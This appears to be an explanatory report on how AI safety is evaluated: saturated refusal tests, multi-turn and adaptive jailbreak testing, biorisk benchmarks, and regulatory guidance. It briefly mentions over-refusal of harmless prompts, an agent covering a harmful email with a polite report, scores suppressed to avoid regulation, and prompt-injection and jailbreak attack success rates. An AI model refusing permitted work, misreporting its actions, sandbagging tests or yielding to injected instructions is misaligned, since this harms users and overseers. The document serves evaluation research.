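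Single-turn tests began to count for less once models handled almost every request safely. Anthropic's election test, for example, has 300 harmful requests. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless reply to all but one, and the four other recent Claude models in the comparison scored 100%. The test can confirm that a new model has not become much worse, but it can't show which of those four is safest.

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes its older "Standard" test sets as "relatively saturated". It now reports results on conversations that represent difficult cases from real use, which it chose because its existing models did not yet respond ideally to them. OpenAI warns that error rates on these cases are much higher than in ordinary traffic.

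Choosing cases this way makes a test difficult again, but it puts older models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each mishandle 5% of requests, and their failures overlap only by chance. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 95%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Other AI models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse than Astra. Part of Astra's lead therefore comes from how OpenAI built the test.

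Replacing the cases also makes it harder to track scores over time. OpenAI advises against directly comparing the new scores with those in previous cards, because its policies, graders and data have changed.

### Intent that emerges over a conversation

A fixed list also depends on a grader being able to recognise a harmful request without seeing the rest of a conversation. In some of OpenAI's new tests on self-harm and violence, the conversation as a whole can reveal what the user intends, but typically no single message does. A model could respond well to every request on a single-turn list and still miss the danger in these conversations.

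Anthropic tests this with simulated users. Its policy experts write a description of a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the part. A conversation counts as a success only if the model under test behaves appropriately throughout. The results for Claude Mythos 5.1, without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer product, differ greatly from the single-turn results:

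| Subject | Single-turn: harmless replies | Multi-turn: appropriate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. If 99.3% of a model's replies were appropriate and its errors were independent, it would get through about 93% of ten-reply conversations without a mistake. That share would fall to 60% if only about 95% of its replies were appropriate. So unless the conversations were very long, their length alone doesn't explain the self-harm result. The simulated users were probably harder to respond to safely, and the graders may have been stricter. With the consumer product's instructions added, the self-harm score rose to 94%.

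Multi-turn tests are also less precise. The 60% has a margin of error of 14 points, so we can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 is better than Mythos 5, which scored 54%. Narrowing that margin to one point would take roughly 200 times as many conversations.

### Attackers who adapt

OpenAI now runs its fixed set of jailbreaks alongside a test in which an automated attacker can respond to the model's answers and change its strategy. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's *n* attempts. If it resisted 99% of attempts and these were independent, it would pass 90% of the time against 10 attempts and 37% of the time against 100. A model with a nearly perfect refusal rate on a fixed list may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

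The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic tested how well its models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. On 40 coding scenarios, one automated attacker succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, and a stronger one succeeded in 19.5%. Both had trained on the test scenarios, an advantage real attackers would usually lack. The model was the same in both tests, so the lower figure mostly reflected the first attacker's weakness. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

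Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results that outsiders can compare across developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, had put 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks on the tracker by early December 2026, and it keeps the test items private. Its chemical and biological safeguard tests combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The scores give the chance that one attempt obtains prohibited help:

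| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also runs public competitions to collect new attacks. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so an average participant is a poor guide to what the most skilled can do. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. New attacks keep the tests from becoming outdated, but a model's score may then change because the attackers have improved.

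### Harm in an action

A model that can use tools can cause harm even when its final reply contains nothing objectionable. It might send a threatening message through a user's email account and then politely report that it has finished, and a grader that read only that report would find nothing wrong.

AgentHarm (2024) was an early test of harmful requests to models with tools. It scored whether a model refused and whether it carried out a harmful multi-step task. OpenAI's card for Astra likewise scores the actions a model takes, including those through services connected to ChatGPT. In biology, BioSecBench-Refusal (2026) gives agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard, to test whether they notice the hazard without obstructing ordinary work.

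Anthropic runs two tests of malicious requests to agents. One has 61 coding requests, each repeated ten times, and the other has 112 tasks in which the model operates a computer. The models rank differently on each:

| Model | Harmless replies, single-turn | Malicious coding requests refused | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 85.7% |
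| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 84.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest coding requests but the most computer tasks, so neither agentic result would predict the other, and the single-turn scores would not predict either. The sets are small, though, so the seven-point gap between Opus 5 and the other models on coding amounts to about four of the 61 requests.

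Tools may also affect what a model will write. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that deep research agents, which search for sources and combine them into a report, had an average harm score 32.3% higher than ordinary models and refused much less often. The agents and the ordinary models were different systems, so tools may not account for the whole difference.

### A regression that a fixed list caught

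Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's main single-turn test, which covers 16 subjects in seven languages. Its replies were harmless 94.67% of the time, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5, which means about 53 harmful replies per thousand instead of 29. The margins of error are less than one percentage point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic traced most of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to decline the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the replies it marked as harmful also discouraged drug use. With the consumer product's safety instructions, the rate rose to 99.53%, almost the same as for the previous version. The regression therefore mainly affects outside developers who build on the model without such instructions.

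The multi-turn tests found weaker results on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, but Anthropic judged performance comparable overall. A change of two or three points would fall within the margin of error of most of its conversation tests, whereas a large single-turn set can detect the change and show which subject it came from.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another slight fall in single-turn performance, again mainly on illegal drugs. In multi-turn conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A developer that used only one of these formats would have missed some of the changes.

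### BioTIER's two-sided test

Marshall and colleagues make the best case for keeping fixed lists of prompts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts. Of the 398 that a model should decline, 249 concern the small body of knowledge most relevant to a catastrophe, and 149 concern research that could be misused but should be open to verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though some concern sensitive subjects.

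A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, so a developer can't score well on both by making its model refuse everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index based on the same balance. The index combines four public tests with one that checks whether models still refuse under common attacks.

Marshall and colleagues ran 52 models on every prompt ten times. The models declined between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, so this list is far from saturated across the industry, even though developers' own lists may be. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, which leaves them little room to improve. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which declined the largest share of hazardous prompts, answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless ones. Its wrong refusals were mostly on subjects close to the boundary between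 harmless and hazardous.

The list also showed a gap that an overall refusal rate would miss. A single theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

Because the prompts and grading stayed the same, the researchers could also detect changes in models that were already on the market. They retested four on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run:

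| Model | Hazardous prompts declined, first run | Hazardous prompts declined, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Their scores on harmless prompts changed by about two points at most. Gemini's gain came with a switch to refusals by a separate filter, so the developer may have changed the safeguards around the model rather than the model itself. Testing only before release would miss such changes, and using new prompts each time would make them hard to distinguish from changes in prompt difficulty.

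BioTIER scores partly measure whether a developer agrees with the researchers about what to refuse. A model that declined all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered all 149 on dual-use research would score 63%, even if its developer chose that policy deliberately. The scores also don't reflect whether an answer was accurate or useful, so Marshall and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift. BioTIER doesn't yet cover jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, so a model that scores well could still fail on any of these.

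## What static tests are still used for

Because the BioTIER researchers could cheaply rerun the same prompts, they caught changes in models already on the market. Static capability tests are also cheap to repeat, and testers still use them when that matters more than closely matching the real danger.

### Götting's four tiers of evidence

In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, Jasper Götting replies to people who ask why anyone bothers with tests that don't measure what they care about. He sorts the evidence on AI and biological weapons into four tiers:

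| Tier | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguments from first principles, expert interviews, forecasts | Low | Rarely persuades anyone who is already sceptical |
| 2 | Tests of a model's abilities, run on a computer | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build, and a fraction of that for each new model | Poorly understood link to real harm |
| 3 | Uplift studies in a laboratory | Millions of dollars for one large enough to be reliable | Too slow to repeat for every model, and a design error can hide a real risk |
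| 4 | Actual attacks and near misses | Possibly catastrophic | Arrives too late, and investigators may still struggle to prove that AI made the difference |

Testers can also reuse a benchmark on many models, which spreads out its cost. WMDP's questions cost a little over $200,000, or about $2,000 per model if used on 100 models. An uplift study costing $2 million covers only the models that its participants used.

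Benchmarks are also fast. SecureBio had eight days in April 2026 to test pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. It ran each of its four static tests at least ten times, along with its agentic tasks and about 22 hours of expert conversation. A trial like Active Site's, whose participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory, could not have been completed in that time.

Götting compares benchmarks to test-tube experiments in drug development, which come between reasoning about how a drug should work and giving it to patients. He admits they have serious faults, including two that are more about future models than current ones. Once a high score triggers regulation or expensive safeguards, a company could suppress its model's performance on the test while the underlying ability keeps growing. A model's usefulness may also jump while its scores rise smoothly, as happened when coding agents became good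 enough for many real jobs. Nobody knows what score would mark such a jump in biology, so a steady trend might give no warning.

His argument is about cheap, repeatable testing in general. The second tier includes agentic tasks and long interrogations by experts as well as multiple-choice quizzes. He considers a task in which a model redesigns a pathogen's genome much better evidence than a quiz on college virology. SecureBio writes such tests, so it has a stake in their reputation. But he is right that critics who accept only laboratory trials would have no evidence about most new models.

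### Correlates of uplift

Götting also wants to use cheap tests to estimate uplift. The idea comes from vaccine research, where immune measurements called "correlates of protection" are used to predict whether a vaccine will work, so scientists don't always have to wait to see who falls ill.

To find "correlates of uplift", researchers would first run a laboratory trial and record in detail how people used the model, including where its advice helped or misled them. They would then find or write test questions about those points. If a newer model correctly answers the questions about points where the old model failed, it might help people past those obstacles. After several trials, researchers could check whether models with higher scores also provide more uplift. If so, they could estimate a new model's uplift before its release without running another trial.

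Nobody appears to have shown such a correlation yet. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the Active Site trial was a first step, but no trial has tested whether people succeed more often with 2026 models. Cai says SecureBio has validated some model-written protocols in a laboratory, but that doesn't show whether a novice could follow them.

The existing trials provide little data for calibrating static tests. Participants in Active Site's trial could use models from three companies, so the result can't be matched to any one model's test score. The trial's estimate of the effect was also very imprecise. Researchers would need several trials, each with a different model and a narrower margin of error. Five trials at $2 million each would cost $10 million.

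Even a strong correlation between test scores and uplift could mislead. Cai describes a SecureBio dashboard that tracks frontier models on many biology tests, including other organisations' tests, and scores are rising on all of them. If uplift is rising too, almost any test that newer models do better on will correlate with it, even one unrelated to biology. A virology test would be more convincing if it predicted uplift among models with equal general capability but different knowledge of virology.

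### How much a screen saves

Static tests can be useful as a screen, a cheap first test that determines which models get an expensive one, even if they don't predict uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 50 versions of its models, screens each one for $500, and sends those that pass on to a $50,000 suite of agentic tests.

| | 10 versions pass | 48 versions pass |
|---|---|---|
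| Screening all 50 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Agentic suite for those that pass | $500,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Total | $525,000 | $2,425,000 |
| Agentic suite for all 50, without screening | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Saving | $1,975,000 (79%) | $75,000 (3%) |

These savings ignore the cost of missing a dangerous model. Skipping the suite saves $50,000 for each version that fails the screen. Assuming the suite would catch a dangerous version, skipping it makes sense only if the chance that the version is dangerous, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is less than $50,000. If a miss would cost $1 billion on average, that chance must be below 1 in 20,000.

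In the earlier invented example, one model in ten was dangerous, and failing a good rule-out test reduced a model's chance of being dangerous to 0.3%. If missing a dangerous model cost $1 billion, skipping the suite for a model that failed would still carry an expected loss of about $3 million. A static test therefore can't clear a model that had a substantial chance of being dangerous to begin with.

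The result is different if only one version in 1,000 is dangerous, which might be true of small models or early stages of training. Suppose again that dangerous versions pass the screen 98% of the time:

| | Chance that the version is dangerous | Expected loss from skipping the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| After failing a test that 30% of harmless versions pass | about 1 in 35,000 | about $29,000 |
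| After failing a test that 95% of harmless versions pass | about 1 in 2,500 | about $400,000 |

Only a version that fails the test in the second row can safely skip the $50,000 suite. Screening therefore works best for weaker, smaller or earlier models, which often fail and are probably harmless. Few frontier versions can skip the suite, because almost all of them pass the test and those that fail may still be too risky to exempt.

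The comparison also assumes that a developer without a screen would give all 50 versions the full suite. The developer might instead test two or three thoroughly and ignore the rest. In that case, the screen would provide some evidence about every version for $25,000, half the price of one more full suite.

Vanschoren (2025) recommends a similar system in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre. Every general-purpose model would take low-cost capability tests, along with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below a threshold and showed no warning signs would skip the expensive safety tests, unless they were meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis.

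Vanschoren acknowledges that a model with unremarkable scores on general tests can still help with an attack. A screen based on general ability could therefore miss a model that is unusually strong in biology, so a hazard test such as the VCT would be a useful addition. He also expects static safety tests to become obsolete as models advance, and suggests reviewing them and their thresholds every six months.

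### Comparing developers and generations

Ho and Berg valued benchmarks mainly because readers could compare scores over time and between companies. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 supports their view. The model refused none of the questions on the VCT or the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 0.1% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 4.9% on World Class Biology. SecureBio could therefore compare it with human specialists and with most other models, although some of those models had refused much more often. SecureBio called the agentic results less conclusive, partly because of refusals.

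The expert conversations revealed things that a fixed list of questions could not. Three biologists with doctorates questioned GPT-5.5, and in one case it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. But the biologists found it hard to compare the model directly with GPT-5.4 because the two had different safeguards. Conversations are also hard to repeat exactly, since each question depends on the previous answer.

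Testers can use the same questions and still get scores that aren't comparable. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group of testers from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many of them have developed their methods with little technical exchange, and differences in method can make findings about the same model look inconsistent. To compare scores, they would need to agree on settings, how to count refusals and which version of a test to use. According to NTI, none of the tests directly measures biological risk.

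Long-term comparisons also have to continue when old tests are retired. Götting argues that an unbroken record is possible as long as the tests overlap. Testers can run the same few models on both the old test and its replacement, then use the scores to link the two scales. A saturated test is therefore worth running on at least one more generation of models, even if everyone expects them to pass. The link is reliable only if both tests measure the same ability, which may not be true of tests of virology troubleshooting and obscure expert knowledge.

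### Checking open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop others from retraining the model. So before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it and how much it would add to what was already available.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing time. They used four biology question sets to compare their retrained copy of gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse.

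The copy of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the set that tests tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. On four SecureBio tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

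Comparing gpt-oss with o3 avoids having to decide what score indicates danger. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, so a model no more capable than o3 should be below it too. This reasoning holds only if OpenAI was right about o3 and the tests cover the abilities that matter. The comparison with other open models had a different weakness, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. That probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over the other models, which errs on the side of caution because it overstates how much risk the release would add.

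### Testing whether hazardous knowledge has gone

Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, or keep it out by filtering the training data. Static tests are suited to checking whether this worked because researchers can put the same questions to a model with the knowledge and one without it. The questions have to represent the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove, but they don't have to predict success in a laboratory. Li and colleagues provided some evidence that WMDP's questions are representative when they found similar scores on their public and withheld questions.

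In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text about dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them. They used WMDP's biology questions to measure how much knowledge the filtering had removed. They then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, to see how easily an attacker could restore that knowledge. The filtered models resisted this far better than models treated after training, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

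The guessable questions that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP matter a great deal when the benchmark is used to check whether filtering removed knowledge from a model. One filtered model still scored 49% on those questions. If it had guessed blindly on all the others, it would have scored about 33% on the whole set. A reader who expected 25%, the score for blind guessing, might have concluded that the filtering had left some knowledge behind.

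Static tests can also show when filtering a model's training data has achieved little as a safeguard. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them on biology tests. The two models did about equally well on general tests, and o4-mini's training data had no such cut. If the cut had removed much knowledge, gpt-oss should have done worse on the biology tests, but it did about as well as its general ability would suggest.

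A low score after filtering shows that a model doesn't produce the answers, but the knowledge may still be recoverable. Developers of models that work with biological sequences, rather than answer questions, leave out data on dangerous pathogens. Scale AI and its partners found that harmful knowledge may still persist in these models' internal layers, where common techniques can recover it. Testers of language models therefore need to repeat the questions after trying to restore the knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

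### Early warning during training

A model can gain abilities long before its release, and a developer that tests only the finished version may have little time to prepare safeguards. Static tests require few enough resources that a developer can run them on many snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Wallace and colleagues tracked gpt-oss's score on the free-response Gryphon questions while retraining the model, and saw it climb past the expert baseline. The rise came partly from greater ability and partly from fewer refusals, so a developer that sees a similar rise should check whether ability or refusals changed before concluding that the model has learned something new.

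Early automated test results can help a developer decide when to book experts and whether an uplift trial is worth the cost. Anthropic says it generally tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It uses automated tests, expert questioning and uplift trials, but may skip the trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

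### One static test in the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the mix of evidence has changed. The VCT was the only traditional question-and-answer test in its work on chemical and biological weapons. The main results were:

| Evidence | Basis for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virologists' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
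| Two long agentic virology tasks | Notable above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Designing DNA to get past suppliers' screening | Low concern if the model meets all criteria for 10 pathogens by at least one method | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 |
| Questioning by biology experts | Uplift scale from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 |
| Questioning by chemistry experts | Same scale | Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0 |
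| Planning exercise for teams of a biologist and an AI specialist | Teams with plant disease specialists | The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams |

The VCT result had almost no chance of changing Anthropic's decision. The company was already treating earlier models as past its threshold for known weapons, and it gave the generally more capable Mythos 5.1 the same kind of protections. A score of 0.40 or 0.70 would have led to the same decision, and 0.10 would more likely have pointed to refusals or a software fault than to a harmless model. For models this capable, the VCT is mainly used to check that the testing worked and to continue the record from earlier models.

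The harder judgement was whether the model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic used no static question set for this, relying instead on the human exercises and two computational biology tasks. On one of those tasks, it could compare the model's results with those of 57 people recruited from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold because it had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, made badly calibrated technical claims and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Most VCT questions would reveal little about these weaknesses, because the question writers have already supplied the ideas and framed the problem.

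The human evidence also has problems. Individual experts disagreed widely about the same model in the chemistry ratings, and the planning exercise had only five teams. VCT scores are much more consistent, but the test measures something less important.

### What official guidance says

NIST, the US agency that sets technical standards, announced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency says that automated benchmarks can't meet every testing objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST also asked for comments on when benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods.

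NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of AI measurement bodies, cites scale and consistency as strengths of automated tests. It doesn't cover how to design a test or interpret the results, so a developer could follow all of its advice on running the VCT and still not know how much danger a score of 58% indicates.

The EU's guidance is more specific about where question sets belong. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they meet their legal duties. It allows for automated or question-based tests in three places:

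- **During development:** Developers run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at points they have chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. These tests don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment, but the results can trigger one.
- **In a full assessment:** Question sets are one of several acceptable methods, alongside agentic tasks, attacks by testers and uplift studies. Developers must also include open-ended testing.
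- **For comparison with an earlier model:** Developers can use "light-weight benchmarks" to help show that a model is no more dangerous than one they have already judged acceptable. They can then skip some requirements, including outside testing.

In a full assessment, developers must draw out at least as much ability as a relevant attacker could and show that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A question set would struggle to meet the second requirement as long as nobody has linked its scores to uplift. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests that developers may help show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world, which is much easier than running a laboratory trial.

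The comparison with an earlier model resembles OpenAI's use of o3 and avoids having to decide what score is dangerous. On every test, the new model must score no higher than the older one, apart from a negligible margin of error. The margin matters because an equally capable new model has about an even chance of scoring higher on any given test, so it would score no higher on all of five independent tests only about 3% of the time. But if the margin is too wide, a more capable model could pass as equivalent.

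The code also requires more than matching scores. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other change, such as access to new tools, that would materially increase the risk. These conditions matter for agents because two models can have the same VCT score even if only one can carry out a long task on a computer.
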